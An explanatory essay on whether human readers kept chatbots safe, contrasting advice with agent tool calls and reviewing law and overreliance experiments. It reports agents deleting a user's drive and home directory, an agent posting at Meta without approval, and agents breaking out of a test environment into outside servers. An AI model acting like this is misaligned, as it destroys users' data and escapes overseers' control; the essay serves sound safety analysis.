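# The human reader as an implicit safeguard in chat use of language models

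## What is the claim that human readers kept chatbots safe?

One argument in AI safety holds that a good part of the safety seen in the first few years of mass chatbot use came from the people reading the replies rather than from the models that produced them. Most people in those years used large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text, through chat products such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A person typed a message, read the reply, and then acted on it, argued with it, or closed the window. If the argument is right, the safety may not last once software runs a model's outputs directly, as commands, clicks, payments or sent messages.

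The argument starts from a limitation that OpenAI described in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the launch post for the first tools it attached to ChatGPT. The only thing language models can do "out-of-the-box is emit text". The text may contain useful instructions, but following them takes "another process". In chat use, where the model only returns text to a person who decides what to do with it, that process is the person.

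An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its outputs can change things outside the conversation. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer of fairly simple software, known as scaffolding, that sits between the model and everything else. The scaffolding gives the model a written description of the available tools, such as one that runs commands on the computer and another that sends email. When the model produces text in the agreed format, naming a tool and filling in the details, the scaffolding carries out the instruction and returns the result as more text, to which the model responds. An output that software executes like this is a tool call. The model still only produces text, but no person has to do anything for that text to take effect.

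Many definitions of "agent" include more than this, such as long-term goals or independent planning. Toner and colleagues list four properties that make a system more agentic. The relevant one here is direct action, which means that a more agentic system acts itself instead of giving a human user information or recommendations to act on.

### One request, two routes

Take a small request: "free up space on my disk."

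Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to free up disk space, and it replies with some advice and a command to delete the contents of a cache folder. The command mistakenly points one level too high, at a folder that also holds the user's photographs. It can't do any damage until somebody pastes it into a terminal and presses Enter. Before doing that, the user might recognize the folder name, ask the chatbot what the command does, look it up, or decide that it looks alarming and empty the recycling bin instead. Or they might run the command without reading it.

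If the same request goes to an agent, the same model can produce the same faulty line as a tool call. The software runs it, the photographs are lost, and the person reads about it afterwards in a summary that may well report success. Some agents first show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a single action before it runs, but others do not. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks of an agent and what the agent does. A chatbot's user sees the plan before anything is done, because the user has to carry it out.

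Something close to this has happened more than once. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* describes a user who asked Google Antigravity, a programming tool with a built-in agent, to clear a project's cache. The agent's command deleted the user's entire D: drive. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the user had Antigravity in Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without user input.

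The developer Sebastien Guillemot lost about 700 gigabytes of data in a similar task. According to *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, in Tom's Hardware, Guillemot was tired of agents leaving junk in a temporary folder and asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for a script to clean it up. The first design checked whether an agent was still working before deleting its files, but Guillemot found it too complicated and wanted something simpler. The agent then began an unrequested safety review, and partway through, Anthropic's software switched the job to an older model. According to *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn* (Habbe, 2026), the older model found a real hazard, a link in the temporary folder that could lead the script to files elsewhere on the machine, and wrote a deletion tool that was meant to avoid it. To check that the tool would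 refuse a forbidden target, the agent ran it on Guillemot's real home directory. The tool deleted the directory, and the junk files were left in place.

These are two anecdotes, and nobody can read a failure rate off them. They do show where the reader used to stand. For a chatbot to test a deletion tool on someone's home directory, that someone would have to type the command. Guillemot's case also cuts a little the other way, since a human being did read the first design, and Habbe dates the start of the trouble to the request for a simpler one. (Guillemot blames the safety review.)

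### Disposition, affordance and mediation

Human mediation is everything a person does between a model's output and its effect, including reading, judging, correcting, ignoring or carrying out the output. It comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists five user roles, ordered from least to most agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

A model's disposition is what it tends to do in a given situation, apart from what people then do with its output. One such disposition is the tendency of a model or system to follow the goals its user specifies, which Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues call "user-alignment" in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*.

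An affordance is something a system has the means to do, such as running code or sending email, regardless of how capable it is. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025) uses a similar idea, "action surfaces", for the places where an agent can act. A traditional chatbot's only action surface is the chat interface. Affordances are easy to forget. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* describes a writer asking two agents for help with a task. One of them emailed a colleague, because the writer had earlier given it permission to send mail. If the agent had no means of sending mail, it could only have drafted the email.

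When the disk request goes to an agent instead of a chatbot, the model gains the ability to act, and a human no longer reads its answer before anything happens. Because both changes occur at once, it is hard to tell afterwards which one caused the damage. The model's disposition could be unchanged.

### The claim in three parts

The statement that readers kept chatbots safe packs together three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

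1. Presence: in chat use, a person stood between the model's output and its effect on the world.
2. Prevention: that person stopped or repaired outputs that would otherwise have done harm.
3. Inference: the low harm of chat is therefore weaker evidence about the models than it seems to be.

In chat use, a person almost by definition reads the model's output before it can affect anything else. The description fits awkwardly when the reading itself is the effect, as when someone takes a reply to heart and is harmed by it, because the person between the model and the world is then the victim.

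A person who pastes every command without reading it is present but prevents no harm. The protection a reader provides depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that the reader notices and does not act on. There is no reason to expect this rate to be the same for a systems administrator looking at a delete command and a tired student looking at a plausible footnote.

A count of accidents can't distinguish a careful model from a careless one whose readers catch most of its dangerous outputs. If *p* is the share of outputs that would do harm if someone carried them out, *c* is the catch rate (the share of those outputs that readers catch), and readers act on everything they miss, then the share of outputs that ends in harm is *p*(1 − *c*). Suppose a careless model suggests a million commands, one in a hundred of them dangerous, and readers catch 99% of the dangerous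 ones. The remaining 100 cause accidents. A careful model that suggests a million commands, one in ten thousand of them dangerous, also causes 100 accidents if readers catch none. Without readers, the careless model would cause 10,000 accidents, while the careful one would still cause 100.

The numbers are invented, but the difficulty is real, because a caught mistake leaves little trace. People do not file incident reports about commands they decided not to run. Also, much of what people ask of chatbots, such as a limerick or a meeting summary, could hardly hurt anyone whoever read it, so the record can be clean without help from either the model or the reader.

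### Who has made the argument

Different sources make different parts of the claim that human readers kept chatbots safe, usually in a narrower form. Toner and colleagues state most clearly that a human stands between a chatbot's output and its effects. They write that a chatbot advising a hacker has an effect on the world "entirely mediated by what the human user chooses to put into practice". But the user in that example is the attacker, and the person who decides whether to act on the output can be the source of danger, so the sentence doesn't support the claim that human readers prevent harm.

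The best-known case for keeping people in control is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The paper argues that risks to people grow as users cede control, and it ranks systems by who is in control. At the lowest level, a program only prints the model's output, and the human has control. At higher levels, the output determines which branch of a program runs, then how a tool runs, then whether a sequence of steps continues. At the highest level, the model creates and executes new code, and the system has control.

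Mitchell and colleagues come closest to the claim about readers when they discuss accuracy. They treat error as inherent in the underlying model and present at every level of autonomy. They argue that autonomy amplifies it, because an error leads to a bad choice of tool and then to a cascade of further errors. They reason value by value from product descriptions and earlier literature. They did not count harms at each level, so the paper doesn't show how much protection the human provided at the lowest one.

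In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the false alarm only by cross-checking different warning systems. This is a good example of people catching a machine's error before it caused harm, but they had a second warning system to check against. Someone reading a chatbot's answer often has no second source to compare it with.

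*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) opens with a later, blunter version of the claim, that a harmful text output "can be filtered or ignored", while a forbidden tool call may have irreversible consequences as soon as it executes. The paper takes as a premise that readers can prevent harm by ignoring the text. Its experiments instead concern the gap between what models refuse in words and what they do with tools.

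The human reader is one safeguard among several, and losing it matters less where another can do the same job. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. If a chatbot had only suggested the ticket, the user could have ignored it. But Shavit and colleagues name several parties who could have prevented the agent's purchase: the developer, by making the model more reliable; the company deploying the agent, by requiring approval before it acted; the user, by not delegating purchases; and the airline, by requiring a human's consent.

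### Why the record of chat matters

Vast numbers of people have used chatbots since late 2022, and most conversations end without anything terrible happening. An optimistic reading is that the methods for making models behave seem to be working. The policy of releasing AI in steps also depends on the lessons of one step applying to the next. OpenAI cited this policy when it introduced plugins gradually to study their safety in real use.

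If the three-part claim holds, the optimist has credited the model alone with a safety record that the model and its human reader produced together. Discounting that record leaves less evidence that models have safe dispositions, but it gives the pessimist no evidence that their dispositions are unsafe.

### From the chat window to agents

When ChatGPT launched, it could only reply. On March 23, 2023, OpenAI began adding plugins: a web browser, a tool for running code, and links to outside services including Expedia, Instacart and Zapier. OpenAI restricted its own two tools. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the code ran in a sealed environment with no internet access. OpenAI also warned that plugins might take "harmful or unintended actions", and its testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to send fraudulent and spam emails. The Center for AI Safety's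 *AI Safety Newsletter #1* objected that plugins would give future autonomous systems easy access to the real world. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic connected its model to Zapier, and through it to more than 5,000 apps.

In the same year, open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI wrapped language models in software that kept them working step by step toward a goal. *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, in The New Atlantis, quotes AutoGPT's warning that its "continuous mode" might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". These early agents usually got stuck, so their incompetence was also a safeguard for a time. As late as May 2024, when Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library in Washington, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

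Anthropic released a test version of "computer use" in October 2024, which lets a model operate a desktop by moving the pointer and typing. Claude Code, its agent for programmers, followed in February 2025. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that by default Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and command. A person therefore still had to approve each action, though they may not have read it first. That June, MIT Technology Review's *Are we ready to hand AI agents the keys?* (2025) noted that agents can be as chaotic and unpredictable as the chatbots before them.

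According to One Useful Thing, a large group of agents in an OpenAI security test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. The agents were running without the safeguards of consumer products, and none had instructions to consult a person. Meanwhile, ordinary products were ceasing to ask users to approve each step. In March, Anthropic had introduced auto mode, which replaced most permission prompts with an automated check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans from August 14, and the company scheduled the same change to most of its Claude apps for the last week of October.

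## How does giving advice differ from taking action?

Before a chatbot's reply can change anything in the world, a person normally has to read it, understand it, judge whether it is right, decide whether to act on it, adapt it to the circumstances, and carry it out. People rarely follow these six steps in order, and they often skip some. But each step can stop or reduce a mistake, and some can do so even when the person is bad at spotting errors.

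### Six links between output and effect

The owner of a small plumbing firm might give a model a spreadsheet of 200 customers and ask for reminders to everyone who owes money. The model misreads a column and writes stern letters to 140 people who have already paid. In a chat window, the owner has a chance to catch the mistake before sending the letters, but an agent with access to the firm's email account sends them itself.

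A chat reply has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it, which creates a delay. The letters sit in the chat window until the owner gets round to them, and if the owner never does, no customer receives one. A tool call takes effect unless something stops it, even if nobody reads it. This may be the largest difference between the two cases, and it doesn't depend on anyone's skill. A designer can restore some of the delay, for instance by holding outgoing mail for ten minutes, but that only helps if somebody looks at the mail in that time.

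The owner can't do much with a reply that makes no sense, so having to understand it filters out nonsense. Software also rejects some nonsense. For example, a command with a typing error often fails. But this kind of software mostly checks form, so a mail server will deliver a well-written email to the wrong customer.

Judging draws on local knowledge that the spreadsheet doesn't contain. The owner may remember that one customer paid in cash on Tuesday, or find it odd that 140 out of 200 customers are behind when the bank balance looks healthy. An agent has only the information that somebody wrote down and gave it access to.

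People leave many of a chatbot's suggestions unused for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, and this also reduces harm. The formula in the previous section, *p*(1 − *c*), assumed that readers act on every dangerous output they fail to catch. If *a* is the share of uncaught outputs that are acted on, the share of outputs that ends in harm becomes *p*(1 − *c*)*a*. When software executes every output, *a* is 1. A reader who catches nothing (*c* = 0) but follows only one suggestion in ten (*a* = 0.1) cuts the harm per output by 90%, provided that they pick dangerous suggestions as often as harmless ones. The reader also loses 90% of the benefit, and each suggestion they follow is as risky as before.

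A person who adapts a model's advice before acting on it can correct a sum or soften the wording for an old customer. People also sometimes introduce errors by changing a correct instruction. An agent can revise its work too, but if it learns of a problem from the result of its first attempt, it has already acted, for example by sending an email.

Carrying out advice by hand takes effort, which limits how many times a person can repeat a mistake before someone notices it. A business owner sending 140 letters by hand needs most of a morning, and can stop if a customer phones to complain by the tenth. An agent can send all of them before anyone has opened one. The effort offers little protection against a single catastrophic step, though, because a command that wipes a disk takes no more typing than one that lists its contents.

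The person who carries out a step is also answerable for it. The owner's name is at the bottom of the letters, so the owner has a reason to check them before sending them. If an agent sends them, the owner never sees the letters but still has to answer to the customers for them afterwards.

Some of these protections work even against a person who means harm. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic AI systems, gives the example of a chatbot user who deploys malicious code that a model wrote. This user's judgment is no safeguard, but attacks still take the user time and effort, which limits how many they can carry out in a day. When an AI system can execute actions directly, those limits no longer apply to attackers either.

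### What the text of an output leaves out

Judgment is the hardest of these links to replace with software that inspects outputs. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) gives a formal account of why. It treats the harm of a text, such as defamation or instructions for wrongdoing, as a function of the text alone, written *h*(out(*a*)), where out(*a*) is the text the model emits. For an action, it compares auth(*a*), the authority the action exercises, with *A*, the authority the user granted. An action oversteps when auth(*a*) is not contained in *A*.

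A command to delete user number 7731, for example, could be routine housekeeping or a disaster, and nothing in the command shows which. It also doesn't show whether the agent is acting on the user's own wish or on an instruction that an outsider planted in a document the agent read.

In chat use, the person who acts on the model's advice usually knows what they meant to allow. For example, a plumber who uses a model to draft payment reminders doesn't need to write a rule against sending them to customers who have paid, because the plumber sends each one and never wanted to ask those customers for money.

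However, Li and Zhao draw the line between text and action too sharply. The harm of a text depends partly on what happens to it next, but they hold that the same disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it and whatever system surrounds it. A false news story that stays in one chat window can mislead at most the person who requested it, while a program that posts the same story to a million accounts can do far more damage. What the user has authorized also need not be hidden from the model, since a developer can write at least some of the permissions into its instructions.

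Even if both objections are right, an output alone often doesn't contain enough information to tell whether carrying it out would do harm, and a person who has to act on it often knows some of the missing facts.

### Directness of impact

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) defines "directness of impact" as the degree to which a system's actions "affect the world without mediation or intervention by a human". The paper lists it as one of four characteristics that make a system more agentic, along with underspecification (people give the system a goal but not a method), goal-directedness (the system acts as if it had a measurable objective) and long-term planning.

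Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, chooses and reads the papers, and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and searches the literature itself. The user no longer has to specify which papers are relevant, and may be unable to do so.

Directness is not necessarily dangerous by itself. Many factory robots run with little human intervention, but Chan and colleagues note that they stay inside the factory and affect only what they are making. Problems are more likely when directness is combined with underspecification, because a vague request requires a lot of judgment and a direct system has no person to exercise it.

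Even a careful reader can miss some harms. Chan and colleagues describe systemic, delayed harms, in which each decision looks trivial but many together do damage. They mention evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. A landlord who checked every suggested rent could judge whether it suited one apartment, but not how thousands of similar suggestions were affecting the market.

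The paper gives a definition and examples but no scale for directness, even though its definition makes directness a matter of degree. The six links provide a rough scale, based on how many of them a person still performs and how much time and knowledge the person has to perform them.

Chan and colleagues also insist that calling a system agentic does not reduce the responsibility of the people behind it. They compare those people to employers, whom courts can hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

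### Books and charts

Courts were separating advice from other things that cause injury long before chatbots, usually in order to settle who pays.

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher and lost. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that the ideas in a book are not a "product". Strict liability, under which the seller of a defective product pays even if it took every possible care, therefore did not apply. The court also found that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate.

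The Ninth Circuit thought the plaintiffs had a stronger argument when they compared the mushroom guide to an aeronautical chart, which several courts had already held to be a product. One of those courts remarked that few things for sale are potentially more lethal than a navigation aid that omits the highest ground around a landing site. But the Ninth Circuit likened a chart to a compass, and the guide to a book on how to use one. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for may also be a product, like the compass.

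The court's main concern was free expression, and the judges feared that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. They also refused to make an exception for instruction manuals, because they saw no clear way to separate a book on how to exercise properly from one on how to live a good life. The court did not say that readers are a safeguard, and having a reader would not distinguish a book from a chart, since pilots read charts too.

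A New York case that the court cites is more relevant to the reader's role. A student was hurt doing a science project described in a textbook. The New York court held that the intended use of a book is reading, and that reading had not injured the student.

The six links help explain why a chart might deserve stricter treatment. Someone who finds a mushroom can compare it with the picture, ask an expert, or leave it in the ground. A pilot descending through cloud still carries out the last step but has lost most of the means to judge it, because the pilot can't compare the chart with the mountain until it is too late.

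*Winter* is a poor guide to what a chatbot company owes its users, because Putnam neither wrote nor edited the book, whereas a chatbot's developer built the system that composes the text. The case also shows that legal responsibility is different from actual protection, since the mushroom pickers had all six links available to them and still ate the mushrooms.

### Advice that a doctor can check

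American drug law relies on an intermediary more explicitly. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug generally meets its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor rather than each patient. The reasoning is that the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risks. Some courts have made an exception for mass vaccination programs, in which no doctor weighs the risks for each patient.

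The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about patients. Since Congress changed the law in 2016, the agency has regulated some of this software as medical devices but not the rest, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley.

The current rules are in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that the agency issued on January 29, 2026 to replace a version from January 6. Software has to meet four conditions to escape regulation as a device:

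1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from medical instruments.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports the professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

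The fourth condition describes a working reader in some detail. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data and methods lie behind a recommendation and how well the software did in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or corrupted information about the patient, so that the professional can allow for it. The third condition protects selection: a list of treatment options satisfies it, and a specific directive does not. (Where only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules if the software meets the other conditions.)

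Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from factors such as blood pressure and smoking history. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA regulates it as a device.

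The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice, or to miss something because no alert appeared. The FDA says this bias gets worse when there is no time to consider other information. The reader's qualifications also matter, since software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers meets the definition of a device no matter how well its recommendations are explained.

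This is the most careful legal description of a human safeguard among these examples, but it covers only whether the software gives a doctor the means and time to review a recommendation. A doctor who has both may still accept the recommendation without reviewing it, and experiments are needed to measure how often people do that.

### Scores that others follow

European data protection law has had to deal with decisions in which a human is formally involved but does very little. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes, or to which the person explicitly consents.

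SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan. A lender turned down an applicant after SCHUFA supplied negative information about them, and the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score but not how it had weighted the data, which it called a trade secret. It also argued, in effect, that it only gave advice, because it sent information to its partners and they made the actual decisions.

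The EU's Court of Justice rejected that defense in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the referring German court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) stresses that this factual finding is what makes the score a decision. On that reading, the same score could be advice at a bank that often overrides it.

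The CJEU's second reason was that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation of the score from either company. The applicant could not demand one from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision. The bank could not give one, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrives at a score.

The European test is better than the American one for judging whether readers protect anyone, because it depends on what the people in the middle do, not on what they have the means to do. It is still indirect, because a loan officer who studies every file and agrees with a good score would refuse loans at about the same rate as one who never opens a file. The two would differ only when the score was wrong, so the figure that matters is how often officers catch a wrong score, which the judgment doesn't include.

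### Cases in between

Some chat use is very close to direct execution when measured by the six links. A user who copies a command from a chat window and runs it without reading it also skips understanding and judging it. The user still has a little protection, because they run one command at a time and see the result before asking for the next, whereas an agent may run fifty in a row. This protection doesn't help if the first command is destructive.

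A model with no tools can still act without a human reader. Suppose a company has a model label each complaint "refund" or "no refund", and a second program pays out whenever the label is "refund". The label looks as harmless as any chatbot reply, but nobody reads it before the money is paid, so it can do harm without persuading anyone. The harm is limited because the second program can only issue refunds. A wrong label can cost the company a refund but can't delete its customer records. Directness and affordance are therefore separate, and a system can have a great deal of one and little of the other.

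An incident at Meta in 2026 is harder to classify as advice or action. According to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, an employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that another employee acted on the advice, which was partly wrong. For almost two hours, engineers then had access to sensitive company and user data they weren't authorized to see. Meta classed the incident as "SEV1", its second-highest severity level.

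News reports called the agent "rogue". A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson also said that the employee knew they were dealing with a bot, and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who followed the advice had known better or done other checks.

Both descriptions are partly right, because the incident had two steps. The agent first acted directly by posting its answer, which left the engineer who ran it no chance to read the draft beforehand. Another person then read the advice and could have questioned it, but missed the mistake and made the change that exposed the data.

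Like SCHUFA, Meta argues that its system only supplied information and that somebody else acted on it. This seems to be an accurate account of who changed the settings, but it is weak reassurance, because it means that the safeguard was a person and that it failed. The reader's mistake may not fully explain the breach. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that Meta's internal report listed other contributing issues, but doesn't specify them. Engadget also cites a source who saw no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access, and suggests that this may have been luck.

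## How often do people catch a model's errors before acting on them?

The engineer at Meta who acted on a bad answer shows that a reader can miss a mistake. Nobody counts the mistakes that readers catch in ordinary use, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Researchers either make a model give wrong answers or compare its answers with an answer key written by experts, and then record what people do.

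Studies mostly report overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. If people accept 80% of the wrong outputs they see, the catch rate is at most 20%. It may be lower, because a person can reject a wrong answer without noticing the error.

### Puzzles with a rigged assistant

The largest set of planted errors comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), in which two Wharton School researchers gave 1,372 people seven short puzzles of a kind that tempts almost everyone into the same wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

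Most participants had a chat window with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, next to the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation. Participants could choose whether to consult it and could write down any answer.

In Study 1, people with access consulted the assistant in a little over half of the trials. When they did, they followed it in 92.7% of the trials where it was right and 79.8% of those where it was wrong. The table restates these figures, and those from the two later studies, as rejections, meaning cases where someone consulted the assistant and then gave a different answer.

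| Group | Rejected a wrong answer | Rejected a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% |

Catching errors means rejecting wrong answers more often than right ones. Someone who tossed a coin over each piece of advice would reject half of the wrong answers, but also half of the right ones. Readers in Study 1 rejected wrong answers a little more often than right ones. In Study 3, the difference was very small for readers who got neither pay nor feedback, and Shaw and Nave found that it was not statistically reliable. People given 30 seconds per puzzle rejected right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, though some may simply have run out of time.

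The participants in the last row rejected more than twice as many wrong answers as the unpaid group, and fewer right ones, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. Because they received the money and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which helped. The paid group also did much better on the one puzzle that everyone had to solve without the assistant, with 64.2% correct against 42.4%, so part of the improvement probably came from thinking harder about the puzzles rather than from being more suspicious of the assistant.

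There are good reasons not to apply the 79.8% figure to everyday chat. The assistant was wrong about half the time, far more often than a successful product would be on simple questions. Its wrong answers were also the ones people tend to give themselves. Participants without an assistant solved only 45.8% of the puzzles, so many of those who "followed" a wrong answer would have given the same one on their own. The harm is better measured by accuracy, which fell to 31.5% when the assistant was wrong and rose to 71.0% when it was right.

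The 79.8% is still a fair measure of the reader's value as a safeguard, because a reader who would have made the same mistake alone offers no protection against it. The assistant also made people more confident, although half of its answers were wrong. Participants with access to it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it.

### Errors in longer work

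In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in tasks that look more like office work than puzzles with one short answer do. Their 77 participants, recruited from two universities, used a chat program built on GPT-4 to rank survival gear for the moon and the desert, summarize a 700-word scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The summary contained 11 planted errors and the travel advice contained 20. One of the summary's errors was that sneezing flushes out cells, when the article explained that it flushes out particulates. If a participant objected to an error in the summary, the model stood by it.

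In the summary and trip tasks, Liu and colleagues scored overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. They wanted to find out how careful and careless users behave, so their study is a poor source for a single catch rate. They logged clicks, scrolling and pasting. In the trip task, people with high overreliance scores pasted text five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. Those with low scores pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. Low scorers also tended to read the task closely before turning to the model.

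In the ranking task, a small group of people questioned the model about an answer and then accepted its reply. They evidently found something odd, but the model had made the error itself and had been instructed to defend it.

### Filtering medical advice

Researchers can study errors without planting them if experts have already settled the right answers. In Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of the scenarios. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own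 knowledge.

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than people who didn't use them. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do.

The figures for individual suggestions come closest to measuring how well readers filter out errors. In a typical chat, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, a slight improvement. The number of wrong conditions therefore fell from about 1.46 in the chat to 0.82 in the final list, and the number of right ones fell from 0.75 to 0.51. If everything on the lists came from the models, participants dropped roughly 44% of the wrong suggestions and 32% of the right ones. These shares are rough because some conditions were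 probably the participants' own ideas.

Some of the wrong suggestions started with an incomplete question from the reader. In 16 of the 30 chats that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Such omissions also weaken the reader as a check, because a person who doesn't know which symptom matters won't notice that the answer ignores it.

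Readers could not see other errors from their own chats alone. Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one of them to seek emergency care, which was correct, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Comparing the two replies would have shown that at least one was wrong, but each participant saw only their own.

Nobody in this study was ill or had to call an ambulance. A person in real pain might question the model further, call a relative, or panic. The experiment measures judgment in a hypothetical situation, so it can't show how many people would actually have followed the advice to lie down.

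### Trusting a confident tone

Readers who can't check an answer may go by how sure it sounds. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, estimated how dangerous that habit is by multiplying two rates. The first, which they call the overconfidence rate, is the share of a model's strongly worded answers that are wrong. They measured it on thousands of multiple-choice exam questions, after prompting the models to express how certain they were. The second is the share of strongly worded answers that people rely on. For that they showed bilingual participants hard geography questions and only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. The product is the "overreliance risk":

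overreliance risk = overconfidence rate × reliance rate

For GPT-4o in English, 11.26% of strongly worded answers were wrong and people relied on 66.34% of such answers. Multiplying the two rates gives a risk of 7.47%. In Japanese, the rates were 14.85% and 78.91%, for a risk of 11.72%. The risk for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, was 25.20% in English and 54.95% in Japanese.

This product has the same form as the *p*(1 − *c*) of the first section, restricted to answers that sound certain. It also makes the strong assumption that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, because participants never saw the answer itself and so had no chance to recognize a false one. Shaw and Nave's figures suggest that this overestimates reliance on wrong answers, but not by much for unpaid readers.

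In these results, the model matters far more than the reader. Across the languages tested, reliance on strong wording ranged from 55% to 79%, while the overconfidence rate ranged from 11% to 77%. The method explains part of that contrast. Rathi and colleagues applied one reliance rate per language to all three models, although someone who used the worst model for a week would presumably learn to trust it less.

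GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in the other languages, which might help protect readers from its errors. But the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, and this canceled out much of the benefit.

### Not catching an error, but not using it either

People can avoid a model's errors either by catching them or by not using the answer that contains them, and several of these experiments do not separate the two. In the Copenhagen task, a participant who left a museum out of the itinerary also left out the planted error about its ticket price, and Liu and colleagues scored this the same as spotting the false price.

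Shaw and Nave's Study 1 allows a rough separation. Take all the trials in which the assistant had a wrong answer ready. In about 47% of them, participants never asked it. They asked and accepted the wrong answer in about 42%, and asked and rejected it in about 11%. So the assistant's error failed to reach the answer sheet in well over half of the trials, and for most of these the reason was that nobody had consulted it. (Plenty of those people will have come up with the same wrong answer unaided.)

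This second protection corresponds to a low *a* in the previous section's formula, *p*(1 − *c*)*a*, where *a* is the share of uncaught outputs that people act on. It is more fragile than it seems because it depends on people being content to do without an answer.

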